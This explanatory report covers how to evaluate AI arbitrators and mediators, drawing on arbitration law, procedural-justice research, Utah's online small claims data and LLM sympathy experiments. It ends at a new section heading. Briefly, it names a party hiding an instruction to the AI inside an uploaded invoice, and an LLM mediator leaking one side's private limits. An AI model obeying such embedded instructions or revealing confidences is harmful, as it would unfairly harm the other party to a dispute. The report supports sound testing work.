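# Evaluating AI systems as arbitrators and mediators

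## What arbitrators and mediators do, and what a test of one must show

Arbitration and mediation are the two main ways of settling a legal dispute without a judge. In arbitration, the parties agree to obey a third person's decision. In mediation, a third person helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one. AI systems have begun to draft arbitrators' decisions, assist courts with small claims and act as mediators in experiments. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can read and write ordinary language. Before handing a dispute to one, a court or a company needs to know whether it favours one side, whether it gives both sides a proper hearing and whether a clever party can sway it.

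### One unpaid invoice, three procedures

A contractor retiles a client's bathroom and sends an invoice for $9,000. The client pays $6,000 and withholds the rest because several tiles have cracked and the job ran three weeks late. The contractor replies that the client chose a brittle tile and that the supplier caused the delay.

If the contractor sues, a judge hears both sides, applies the law and decides the case, and the loser can usually ask a higher court to look for mistakes. Some courts handle claims of this size through a website or an app. This is called online dispute resolution (ODR), and it may not involve AI.

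The contract may instead send disputes to arbitration. The arbitrator, often a lawyer paid by the parties, reads what each side files, may hold a hearing, and issues an award, a binding written decision that courts will enforce. If the contractor is a large firm with the same clause in every contract, it is a repeat player, meaning it comes before the same arbitration body many times while the client comes once.

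A mediator, unlike an arbitrator, is a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution", in the words of the Singapore Convention, a treaty on settlements reached through mediation. Our mediator might talk to each side alone, learn that the contractor needs cash this month and that the client mostly wants the cracked tiles replaced, and suggest $2,000 now plus a day's repair work. Either side can say no. If they cannot agree, the mediation ends in impasse and they can sue or arbitrate.

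An arbitrator's mistake is hard to undo. Many countries base their arbitration statutes on the Model Law that UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006. Under the Model Law, a court can annul an award (also called setting aside or vacating it) only on a few listed grounds, such as a party's inability to present its case. An ordinary error of law is not one of them. The losing party has three months to apply for annulment. UNCITRAL wrote these rules for international commerce, but some countries also apply them to domestic disputes, so they could well cover a dispute over a bathroom.

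American law is just as strict about when courts may overturn an award. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant, Mattel, disagreed over who should pay to clean up pollution at a former factory site. After a court settled part of the dispute and mediation of the rest failed, they agreed to arbitrate, on the condition that the trial judge would overturn any award that rested on a legal error. Mattel's lease required it to obey environmental laws, but the arbitrator read Oregon's drinking water statute as a health law and found for Mattel. The judge thought this reading was plainly wrong and threw out the award. The arbitrator then followed the judge's reading and found for the landlord. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the grounds listed in the Federal Arbitration Act are the only ones available under the Act's quick form of review, so parties cannot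 add legal error to them by contract. The majority left open whether another route, such as state law, might allow closer review.

Justice Souter reasoned that full review would slow arbitration by turning it into a prelude to litigation. Limited review is a sensible trade-off when the parties have picked an arbitrator they trust. With an AI arbitrator, it makes testing beforehand nearly the only safeguard against legal error, because one system may repeat the same error in a thousand awards and courts may have no power to correct any of them.

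A mediator doesn't decide the dispute but can still harm a party. A mediator who asks the client a friendly question like "How much of the $3,000 can you manage?" is taking the debt for granted. One who wants a settlement may press whichever side seems readier to give way. And if the client admits in a private session that she would go as high as $2,500, the mediator can reveal her limit just by proposing that amount.

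The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), adopted jointly by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, require that each party come to a "voluntary, uncoerced decision". A mediator must not undermine that for the sake of higher settlement rates, and must not convey "directly or indirectly" what a party disclosed in a private session unless that party consents. The standards don't show how often human mediators break these rules. They do rule out judging a mediator by settlement rate, since a mediator can have a high rate while putting heavy pressure on the parties.

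Keeping confidences is especially difficult for an LLM, which may have both sides' private messages in its context while it writes to either of them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) puts a model in that position. The model learns each side's interests in a short conversation, owes duties to both, and proposes new terms that bind them only if both accept. Such a system is useful because it draws on what the parties tell it in private, but this also means it could reveal one side's secrets to the other. One test would be to replay the invoice mediation with the client's secret limit at $1,500 instead of $2,500 and compare the messages the contractor receives. If they differ, the evaluator would need to judge how much the contractor could work out from the difference.

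### Four properties that come apart

It helps to keep four properties separate.

- Correctness: the decision follows from the facts and the law. (A mediator gives no ruling, so here the word can only cover what the mediator tells the parties about the facts, the law and their options.)
- Impartiality: the decision does not depend on who the parties are, or on anything else without legal bearing on the dispute.
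- Procedural fairness: each side has notice of the case against it, a chance to answer, and a decision-maker who takes the answer into account.
- Resistance to manipulation: a party can move the result only through evidence and argument, and not, for example, by hiding an instruction to the AI in an uploaded invoice.

An arbitrator must be more than impartial or accurate. A coin toss is perfectly impartial and can't be bribed or flattered, but it is useless because it is right only half the time and ignores both sides' evidence. An AI system might read invoices and contracts so well that it nearly always reaches the right result from the contractor's file alone. Even if it were more accurate than any human arbitrator, it would have decided the case without hearing the client. Article 18 of UNCITRAL's Model Law requires that each party be given "a full opportunity of presenting his case",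 and a good guess at what the client would have argued does not meet that requirement.

One system can also be more accurate than another but less impartial. Suppose a test contains 100 invoice disputes, and the contractor deserves to win 50 of them and the client the other 50. System A decides all 50 of the contractors' good cases correctly but only 40 of the clients', while System B decides 43 of each correctly. A is more accurate overall, at 90 percent to B's 86, but all of its errors favour the contractor, and a client with a good case wins 80 percent of the time under A and 86 percent under B. This is a problem if the contractor is a repeat player who chooses which system to write into the contract, and the overall accuracy figures would not reveal it.

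To help protect impartiality, Article 12 of the Model Law requires human arbitrators to disclose any circumstance likely to raise justifiable doubts about it, such as a financial tie to one side. An LLM has no financial or family ties of its own, but the company that sells it may well have one of the parties as a customer, and can disclose that. The model may also have picked up a bias from its training text that nobody knows about and so nobody can disclose, which is why an evaluator has to look for bias in the model's decisions.

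*LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in LLM judgments, divides the possible sources of unfairness into substance factors and procedure factors. Procedure factors include whether a claimant has a lawyer and whether the hearing is broadcast live. Earlier research on human judges suggests that both can matter. For example, judges may see people who represent themselves as less competent, and those people may do worse as a result. According to the study, work on LLMs has largely overlooked procedure factors. The label can mislead, though. A test that finds an AI ruling against a claimant because she has no lawyer shows partiality, but establishing whether she got a fair hearing takes separate evidence.

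### What people count as a fair procedure

Psychologists have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly by asking the people who go through the procedures. *Procedure*, by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, argues that in a democracy, one can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them. Two of its co-authors, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, had founded the field. Sevier (2019), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, traces their later theory, which took truth and justice to be the main aims of legal dispute resolution. Resolving the invoice dispute requires finding out whether bad workmanship cracked the tiles and deciding fairly who should bear the cost of a delay that neither side caused.

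In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tyler describes Thibaut and Walker's central distinction between process control, which is control over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control, which is control over the final decision. Arbitration takes decision control away from the parties but should leave them a good deal of process control, while mediation should leave them both kinds of control. Thibaut and Walker expected people's satisfaction with a decision to depend on how fair they thought the process was, independently of the result, and their data strongly supported this. Later studies found that process control matters more than decision control, or even that only process control matters. This is encouraging for AI arbitration because it suggests that people can accept a decision they do not control if they have had their say.

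*How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* reports a survey of 413 people with live civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah. They preferred procedures in which a third party has control, especially those in which a lawyer speaks for them, and they least liked speaking freely with the other side. They were surveyed shortly after their cases began, so their answers show what they wanted in advance, which may differ from what they would value looking back. Still, an online mediation that has two angry parties chat directly as a way to participate may be offering them what they want least.

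Gerald Leventhal, working separately, proposed six criteria in 1980, which Tyler defines as follows. Consistency means similar treatment and outcomes across people or over time. Bias suppression is a procedure's ability to prevent favouritism. Accuracy means solutions of objectively high quality. Correctability means that bad decisions can be corrected. Representation means that those affected take part in the decision-making. Ethicality means that the process meets general standards of fairness and morality. Only representation overlaps with Thibaut and Walker's scheme.

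Tyler then tested the combined list on 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things contributed independently to whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly: effort to be fair, honesty, ethical conduct, the opportunity for representation, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and lack of bias. Judgments of fairness, covering both results and procedures, explained on average 24 percent of the variation in satisfaction and in attitudes to the authorities beyond what other factors explained. Those other factors, chiefly how well people had done, explained about 1 percent beyond what judgments of fairness explained.

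These numbers come from a single round of telephone interviews. Only 23 percent of the sample had been to court, and just 18 percent of the encounters involved a dispute between two parties. Tyler also found that what counted as fair varied with the situation and not with the kind of person, which is a reason not to apply the weights from a traffic stop to a dispute over an unpaid invoice.

In later work on courts, Tyler reduced the list to four principles. Voice is the chance to tell one's side in one's own words before the decision. Neutrality means applying rules openly and consistently. Respect covers courtesy and regard for people's rights, and trust is the belief that the decision-maker is sincere and cares about doing right by everyone.

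The table lists the older criteria alongside the questions Tyler asked citizens, and adds what an evaluator could observe when an AI system runs the procedure. In the table, a swap test runs the same dispute twice with one legally irrelevant feature exchanged. An invented citation is a legal source the AI made up. Human review means a person checks the AI's draft, can change it, and signs it.

| Criterion | What Tyler asked | What an evaluator can observe |
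|---|---|---|
| Process control, representation, voice | How much opportunity did you have to present your case? | Whether both sides can file evidence and answer each other; whether the decision deals with each main argument |
| Decision control | How much influence did you have over the decision? | In mediation, whether a party can refuse and leave, and how hard the system pushes after a refusal |
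| Consistency | Did your treatment and outcome match those of others, and your own past experience? | Whether the same file gives the same result on repeated runs, and near-identical files give similar ones |
| Bias suppression, neutrality | Did your race, sex, age or nationality play a part? Did the authorities favour one party? | Results of swap tests; how often repeat players win |
| Accuracy | Did the authorities get the information they needed? | Whether the facts in the draft match the file; the number of invented citations |
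| Correctability | Do you know of an agency where you could have complained? | Whether a party can obtain human review, and how often reviewers change the draft |
| Ethicality, respect | Were the authorities polite? Did they show concern for your rights? | Tone towards each side; whether the parties know that an AI is involved and what they can object to |
| Effort to be fair, trust | How hard did the authorities try to be fair? | Nothing directly; the nearest check is whether changing a fact that the AI called decisive changes the result |

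Consistency was the leading criterion in the four studies of Leventhal's list that Tyler reviews, and it is easier to test in an AI than in a human. A human arbitrator given the same case twice may remember the first hearing, but an evaluator can give an LLM the same case a thousand times without it remembering earlier runs. However, a system can be consistent simply by ignoring what is particular about each case. The literature on criminal sentencing that Tyler cites describes the same tension, since judges who tailor a sentence to the offender need the freedom to give different sentences for the same crime.

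Trust is the more troublesome row. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* finds that the legitimacy of courts in the public's eyes depends most on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned for people, and less on whether they seem to decide neutrally and let people have their say. An LLM can easily produce patient, concerned prose for either side, whatever it is about to decide. MacCoun (2005) reviewed three decades of this research, found that people care deeply about process even when they lose, and called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". An AI system could earn high marks for fairness from people it treats unfairly, because a client can report whether the arbitrator was polite and gave her time to explain about the tiles, but not whether she would have won under a different name.

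### Why there is seldom an answer key

To score a system for correctness, an evaluator needs to know the correct answers. Most tests of AI start with an answer key, but disputes rarely come with one, and those that go all the way to a decision are probably the least likely to have one. If both the contractor and the client could see that the contractor would win, the client would have every reason to pay and save the fees. Disputes that last tend to be ones in which each side has a plausible case, and competent people differ on them. The arbitrator and the judge in *Hall Street* read the same lease and the same statute and came to opposite conclusions on a question that decided who paid for the clean-up.

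The usual substitute is a past decision. *DRAssist* (2025), a study of LLMs as aids to dispute resolution, asks a model which party has the stronger case and compares the answer with the party that actually won. It also has the model accept or reject each demand and rate each argument as strong or weak, and scores those answers against a reference set. This is much more informative than a single verdict, because the argument ratings will reveal a system that picks the right winner for the wrong reasons. But the method measures agreement with whoever originally decided the case. If that person favored contractors, a model with the same bias scores well.

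Agreement scores also have a ceiling, because competent arbitrators sometimes disagree. Suppose 70 percent of them would find for the contractor on a given file and 30 percent for the client, and the recorded decision came from one of them at random. A system that always takes the majority view will match the record 70 percent of the time. A second human arbitrator, drawn from the same pool, will match it only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). So a score of 70 percent may look mediocre but be the best possible on such files. To tell whether it is, evaluators need to know how often human arbitrators agree with one another on the same disputes.

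Researchers can work around the lack of an answer key in several ways. They can write a dispute in which the law plainly favours one side, then vary a detail that should not affect the decision. They can also set correctness aside and test only whether the answer stays the same when such a detail changes, which needs no key. In mediation, they can assign each participant a private set of priorities, then calculate how much value the two sides found together. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, examined joint gains of this kind in disputes with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. Each of these methods makes measurement clearer but the dispute less realistic; for example, nobody assigns priorities to the parties in a real dispute.

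### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on AI arbitrators and mediators, and they differ in which of the four properties they can reach.

- Platform records show what real parties did, such as how many took part and how many settled, but seldom what would have happened under another procedure.
- Controlled experiments assign people or models to different conditions at random, so that a difference in results has a known cause.
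- Swap tests look for partiality by changing one irrelevant feature of a dispute, and they work without an answer key.
- Simulations let LLMs play the parties, which makes it possible to run thousands of mediations cheaply, provided that the simulated parties behave enough like people.
- Court review puts a single award under a judge's scrutiny, usually for defects of procedure or authority and only if the loser applies.
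- Surveys record whether people regard a procedure as fair and would accept its result, which is a fact about the people and only indirect evidence about the system.

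## Utah's online small claims system: evidence from real disputes

In 1999 eBay let Ethan Katsh and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts try mediating complaints between buyers and sellers, and one human mediator handled about 200 of them by email. eBay later automated most of this work. A buyer chose the problem from a menu, such as a parcel that never arrived, and the software sent the complaint to the seller and suggested standard solutions. eBay's staff stepped in only if the two could not agree. By 2020 online retailers were settling more than 60 million disputes a year through online dispute resolution (ODR), 90 percent of them without a mediator or judge, according to the National Center for State Courts' *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020).

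Colin Rule, who had run dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, co-founded Modria in 2011 to sell similar software elsewhere. Tyler Technologies, which supplies software to courts, bought the company in 2017. In Collin County, Texas, where Shestowsky (2022) evaluated the court's programme, Modria lets the parties negotiate by text and call in a mediator if they want one.

Courts could not simply copy eBay's success, because eBay's buyers and sellers were already online and the company could refund buyers itself. But someone who owes money on a payday loan may first learn of a court's platform from papers a stranger hands them at the door.

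### From summons to settlement or trial

Utah opened its platform in September 2018. Suppose the contractor from the invoice dispute sues there for the unpaid $3,000. Under the Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018), as revised in 2021, the contractor files a sworn statement of the claim and must register online within seven days. After receiving a summons, the client has 14 days to register or ask the court to excuse her because using the system would cause undue hardship. If she does neither, the contractor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who failed to respond, for up to the full amount of the claim. The penalty is milder if the contractor fails to register, because the court dismisses the claim but usually allows a new one.

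Once both parties have registered, the court has seven days to assign a facilitator. Facilitators are human and often unpaid, and Utah Courts' *Small Claims ODR Volunteer Opportunity* invites the public to apply. The parties and the facilitator write to each other in a chat whenever it suits them. The facilitator can request evidence, talk to either side privately and give an opinion on the claim or the defence. This stage should normally last no more than 14 days.

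If the two sides agree, the facilitator can write up the settlement. The court will enforce a promise of work only if the agreement names a sum to pay if the work is not done, so a deal for $2,000 plus a day's repair work would need to include that sum. If they don't agree, the facilitator tells the court, which sets a trial before a judge 7 to 21 days later.

### Faster cases and missing defendants

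Utah and the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises courts, set ten goals for the programme. They include fewer defaults, more settlements and a more equal burden on first-time and repeat parties, according to ADRIC, a Canadian dispute resolution institute.

The Center's evaluation, published in December 2020, found that there were fewer in-person hearings, that the average time to disposition fell by five weeks for most cases, and that people frequently used the system outside court hours. The announcement gives no figures for defaults or settlements. Utah had sent every small claims case in the participating courts through ODR, so there was no randomly chosen group still using the old procedure. Shorter cases and fewer hearings could also reflect more defaults, because a defendant who never registers can lose within weeks without a hearing.

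*The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (Butler, Mauet and colleagues, 2020), a usability study from the University of Arizona, cites court data showing that only 36 percent of defendants logged in, although just 23 people had opted out. Court staff told the researchers that half the cases that both sides joined ended without a settlement or voluntary dismissal. These figures suggest that the platform resolved about 18 percent of cases in one of these two ways.

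To find out where people got stuck, the researchers recruited eight people in Arizona who resembled typical borrowers, gave each one a mock summons, and asked them to think aloud while working through the case on their own phones. Other researchers played the lender and the facilitator from another room. They deliberately gave no technical help, because help from Utah's real facilitators might be hiding faults in the design. In a rehearsal with four other people, nobody managed to type the web address on the summons, even after repeated attempts. The team switched to a shorter address for the test, but several people still struggled with it. Some sessions planned for 30 minutes took an hour. Participants had trouble throughout the process, from the summons to the settlement, and the team recommended changes to registration, document sharing, the help pages and the explanation of legal options.

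Eight people are too few to estimate how many defendants fail at each step, but when all four people who tried an address failed to use it, the address is plainly a problem. The test of the team's redesign is weaker evidence because Covid restrictions forced the researchers to run it on eight people in their own households, so any improvement could be due to the people as much as the design. The pandemic also prevented the researchers from asking real users whether the process was fair and comparing the answers of repeat players and newcomers.

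### Whether defaults rose or fell

Early in the pilot, Justice Constandinos Himonas of the Utah Supreme Court, who led the project, reported that defaults had fallen from 71 to 54 percent and defendants' participation had risen from 14 to 25 percent (Law360, *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?*). *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup, found that defaults in West Valley City's court had instead risen, from about 43 percent of cases in the two years before online dispute resolution began to 59 percent in the nearly two and a half years after.

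Baseline default rates of 71 and 43 percent can't describe the same set of cases. The two rates may have different denominators. If plaintiffs drop or never serve 40 of every 100 claims, then 43 defaults are 43 percent of the claims filed but 72 percent of those that remain. Anyone comparing an AI system with a court needs to decide first which claims to include in the denominator.

The Markup split the cases by type of plaintiff and found that the default rate rose from 46 to 62 percent when businesses sued but stayed at about one in five when individuals did. The individuals' cases serve as a rough comparison group because they went through the same court, under the same rules, during the same pandemic. Something about the new procedure seems to have mattered more when the plaintiff was a business. In West Valley City, five payday lenders filed 83 percent of all the cases.

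One reason may be the rules on default judgments. The plaintiff has to know to request one, and The Markup found dozens of cases in which lenders did so as soon as the 14 days were up. One of these lenders, Action Rent to Own, had already filed 363 cases under the system when it sued Samantha Thompson in 2021. She missed the instruction to register, which was in the middle of the third page of her summons, and lost by default. She owed $671 for the loan and interest, plus $324 for the lender's court fees. The lender's owner believes that ODR favours defendants, and described settlements with payments as low as $10 a month. That may be true for defendants who log in, even though more people lose because they never log in.

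In Orem, the only other court with enough data, the default rate instead fell from 51 to 46 percent, and the rate for its busiest lender fell from 72 to 62 percent. The Orem figures cover only a year and a half of ODR and leave out cases filed in the year before it began, but they are still a good reason not to treat the rise in West Valley City as an inevitable effect of moving online.

In Thompson's case, the harm occurred before any facilitator had read anything, so a swap test on the facilitator, whether human or AI, would have found nothing wrong.

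Satisfaction surveys can capture people's experience of being heard, which Utah's case records leave out. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal where human members decide the cases that don't settle, asks its users whether it treated them fairly and whether they would recommend it, among other things. Large majorities of those who reply have been positive. But such surveys tend to miss people who never took part. If 36 of 100 defendants join a platform and 30 of them leave satisfied, a survey of participants will show 83 percent satisfaction and include nothing about the other 64.

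### The programme since the evaluations

The State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload* reports that the National Center's evaluators advised Utah to draw on the Arizona findings before expanding statewide. The courts introduced a shorter web address and a QR code in February 2022, about a year and a half after the usability study. A 2023 version of the summons, included in the papers of the Utah Supreme Court's *Ad Hoc Committee on High Volume Case Filings* (2026), mentions ODR at the top of the first page in English and Spanish. The same papers show that the programme had reached 37 local courts by March 2026 and was due to cover the state by the end of the year. The minutes include a comment that people who engage in ODR comply better with their settlements, but give no figures.

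The state also plans to open a new court division for debt collection and evictions in January 2027. Utah's courts received 81,000 debt collection cases in 2025, not counting small claims, and one committee member recalled a study that put the default rate in the mid-to-high 80s percent. The Utah Supreme Court expected the committee to propose, by July 2026, simpler rules for people without lawyers. Finding enough mediators for so many cases could be difficult, and one member suggested in December 2025 that the courts investigate a custom AI agent to "facilitate the ODR experience at a basic level". *Rules of Court-Annexed Alternative Dispute Resolution*, a Utah Courts proposal that was open for comment until July 2026, would put the human facilitators under the ethics code for dispute resolution providers.

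### Why win rates do not reveal bias

Even if Utah fixed the summons and every defendant turned up, counting how often each side wins could fail to reveal bias. George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) explains why. Clear-cut disputes seldom reach a decision, so most decided cases are close ones, and which cases are close depends on how the forum decides. If the forum starts to favour companies, the parties adjust, a different set of disputes becomes close, and claimants may still win about half of them.

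Suppose 1,000 consumers have claims against a company, and the strength of those claims is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. A neutral forum finds for the consumer when the score is above 50, while a company-friendly forum requires more than 70. Both sides know their forum's threshold and can judge a claim's strength fairly well, so they fight only over claims within 10 points of the threshold. Consumers drop the weaker claims, and the company pays to settle the stronger ones.

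| Strength of claim | Number of claims | Neutral forum | Company-friendly forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 400 | Consumer drops the claim | Consumer drops the claim |
| 40–50 | 100 | Company wins | Consumer drops the claim |
| 50–60 | 100 | Consumer wins | Consumer drops the claim |
| 60–70 | 100 | Company settles | Company wins |
| 70–80 | 100 | Company settles | Consumer wins |
| 80–100 | 200 | Company settles | Company settles |

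Each forum decides 200 claims and consumers win 100 of them, a win rate of 50 percent. But 200 consumers with claims between 50 and 70 get money under the neutral forum and nothing under the company-friendly one. This difference shows up only in the claims that are never decided. Under the neutral forum, consumers drop 400 claims and the company settles 400. Under the company-friendly forum, consumers drop 600 and the company settles 200.

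The win rate can also change when the forum is unbiased. If the company reviews its cases more carefully before a neutral hearing and settles 60 of the 100 it was going to lose, consumers win only 40 of the remaining 140, or 29 percent. A critic would conclude that the forum had become biased against consumers, although 60 more of them had been paid without a hearing.

Priest and Klein's result depends on both sides having similar amounts at stake and predicting the forum well, and neither condition is guaranteed. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that under realistic assumptions, a change in the legal standard does shift the win rate, so win rates carry some information. They are most informative while a forum is new. If the neutral forum in the example became company-friendly overnight, the parties would at first keep bringing claims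 between 40 and 60, and consumers would lose all 200. An AI arbitrator's first months of results could therefore reveal more than later years, if someone keeps the records and has comparable earlier disputes.

### The repeat-player problem

Companies like Action Rent to Own have an advantage even in a forum that treats everyone alike. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why by contrasting repeat players with "one-shotters", people who rarely go to court. A repeat player can draft the contract with a future dispute in mind, learn how the forum works and get to know its staff. It can settle cases that might set a bad precedent, and it can accept a loss that helps it win later cases, while the client with the cracked tiles has only one case and needs to win it.

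Private arbitrators may also have a financial incentive to favor companies that could bring them more work. Lisa Bingham looked for this effect in *Employment Arbitration: The Repeat Player Effect* (1997), a study of awards from the American Arbitration Association (AAA). Employees won something in over 70 percent of cases against employers who appeared once, but in 16 percent of cases against repeat employers. However, the two groups of employees differed. Many of those facing one-time employers were managers or professionals with individually negotiated contracts, while those facing repeat employers more often relied on a staff handbook, which usually gives employees weaker rights.

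Alexander Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) examined 1,213 AAA awards from 2003 to 2007 and found that employees won 21.4 percent of the time. They won less often against repeat employers, and less often still when the arbitrator had handled more than one case with the same employer. They won about 12 percent of those cases and 23 percent of the rest. Repeat employers may do better because large employers have better lawyers and are readier to settle cases they would probably lose. That explains the effect of repeated arbitrators less well, since an employer presumably has the same lawyers whoever the arbitrator is. Employers may be choosing arbitrators they know to be sympathetic, or arbitrators may be favoring a source of future work, but win rates alone are not enough to tell which.

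The evidence from consumer cases is less alarming. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *Consumer Arbitration Before the American Arbitration Association* (2009) examined 301 AAA awards. Consumers won some relief in 53.3 percent of the cases they brought, and businesses did in 83.6 percent of theirs. Most of that difference may come from the kinds of claim, because a business typically sues over an unpaid bill that it can document. Consumers won 51.8 percent of their claims against repeat businesses and 55.3 percent against others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap was larger under another definition of a repeat business, which the institute thought might be because those businesses screen cases better.

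Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported a much more lopsided result in *The Arbitration Trap* (2007), with companies winning 94 percent of some 19,000 decided cases at the National Arbitration Forum in California. Nearly all were credit card debts. The Forum gave up consumer arbitration in 2009, after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding its ties to the debt collection industry. Those ties were better grounds for suspicion than the 94 percent figure, since creditors also win most debt cases in ordinary courts, largely by default.

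*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2018) gets around the selection of disputes by studying securities arbitration, where investors must take almost all disputes with their brokers and both sides choose from a randomly generated list of arbitrators. Across roughly 9,000 cases, some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others favoured consumers. The industry-friendly arbitrators were 40 percent more likely to be chosen, apparently because brokerage firms knew the arbitrators' records and investors did not. This is better evidence of partiality than any raw win rate because the lists were random.

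An AI arbitrator's vendor has fees to protect, even though the system itself does not. Human arbitrators vary, but a single AI system decides every case that a company sends it. The company can study many of these decisions and switch vendors if it doesn't like them, while the client sees only one.

### What an audit would need

Most of these questions can't be answered from the records Utah's courts released. When the journalist Todd Feathers requested data on ODR cases, he received the filing date, the parties, the disposition and its date. That was enough to count defaults by plaintiff, but not to tell who had opened the website and given up, what the parties had offered each other, or whether a facilitator had pressed one side harder. If a court or company has an AI run such a platform, an auditor would need the platform to log at least the following.

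- When each defendant received notice, whether they registered, and the last step they completed.
- How every claim ended, including those that the claimant dropped, with the sums claimed, offered, agreed and actually paid.
- How often each party had used the forum before, whether it had a lawyer, and who chose the AI system.
- The complete file in the order in which the AI read it, along with the model's version and instructions, so that the auditor can run swap tests.
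- The AI's messages to each side and, if a person reviews its drafts, both the draft and the final text.

Randomly assigning some similar cases to an AI or a human facilitator would help even more. The court could count everyone it assigned, including those who never log in, and compare defaults and payments without having to guess which kinds of parties had chosen each facilitator.

The most valuable part of the log is what parties tell the facilitator, but Utah's standing order keeps this private after the facilitation ends unless the party who said it approves its release. People may say less about what they can afford to pay if they expect a stranger to read it. A court that wants to audit an AI facilitator would have to either ask parties for consent at registration, which could leave it with an unrepresentative set of cases, or change the rule so that an auditor can read the messages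 under a duty of secrecy.

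## The Chicago experiments: does sympathy for a party change the decision?

Court records make it hard to separate a forum's bias from the parties' choices about which disputes to fight. An experimenter can avoid that problem by writing a dispute, changing one fact and giving each version to a different group of judges. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran used this method on LLMs. They repeated two experiments that other researchers had run on US federal judges, giving AI models nearly the same case materials. Both experiments test whether a decision-maker favours the more sympathetic party.

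### A war crimes appeal in four versions

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges about an hour each to uphold or reverse a conviction in a case based on a real appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting an allied army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether it was enough that he knew about the crimes and helped, or whether the prosecution also had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards them.

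The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant independently. Some judges received an earlier tribunal decision that supports the conviction because it does not require specific direction, and the others received one that does require it. Each judge also read about one of two defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A judge who follows only the law should respond to the precedent and not to the defendant, and law professors whom the researchers surveyed expected the precedent to matter more.

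In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the same appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) then tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on it, running each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the differences between groups reported in the published version of *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026).

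| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | Judges 40%, students 91%, GPT-4o 100% | Judges 83%, students 60%, GPT-4o 80% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | Judges 100%, students 92%, GPT-4o 96% | Judges 88%, students 61%, GPT-4o 72% |

Across both precedents, the judges upheld 56 percent of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93 percent of the unsympathetic one's. The students upheld 77 percent for each. GPT-4o upheld 90 percent for the sympathetic defendant and 84 percent for the unsympathetic one, a small difference that is the opposite of what sympathy would produce and could be due to chance.

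The precedent had the opposite pattern of effects. When it favoured reversal instead of conviction, the share of convictions upheld fell from 98 to 76 percent for GPT-4o and from 92 to 60 percent for the students. The judges' share rose from 65 to 86 percent, contrary to what the precedent supported, but this difference could be due to chance.

These results are better evidence about GPT-4o than about judges. Nearly all of the judges' sympathy gap comes from the top left cell, where only four of ten judges upheld the conviction. Three judges also recorded a reversal although their written reasons suggest they meant to uphold. Only eight judges reversed, seven of them in the sympathetic defendant's case. If those three are among the eight, correcting their decisions would shrink the gap from 37 points to either 31 or 18. The evidence that judges were indifferent to the precedent is stronger,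 because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports no precedent effects among 299 judges from seven countries.

It is also not entirely clear which facts are irrelevant. Posner and Saran note that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant never had a guilty state of mind. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it.

### The same models under other instructions

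Posner and Saran tried to get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it. Sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared.

They then asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right. This time sympathy did make a difference. GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which they describe as the wrong direction. A company that tests an AI arbitrator under one set of instructions and sells it with another may therefore miss a bias that its customers will encounter.

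The published study also reran the appeal on newer models. In twelve of fourteen reruns, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. However, four of the eight reruns in which the model could read the full documents showed a sympathy effect, one of them in reverse. GPT-4o had worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, since the judgment alone averaged 164,000 words. Posner and Saran suggest that these summaries left out the cues about sympathy. That explanation doesn't fit well with their description of the method, which places the cues in the briefs and the agreed facts, both of which GPT-4o received word for word. It seems more likely that models differ in how they respond to the cues. GPT-4.1 showed a sympathy effect at one randomness setting and none at another, so finding no effect in one model does not rule it out in another model,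 or in the same model at a different setting.

### A car accident and a damages cap

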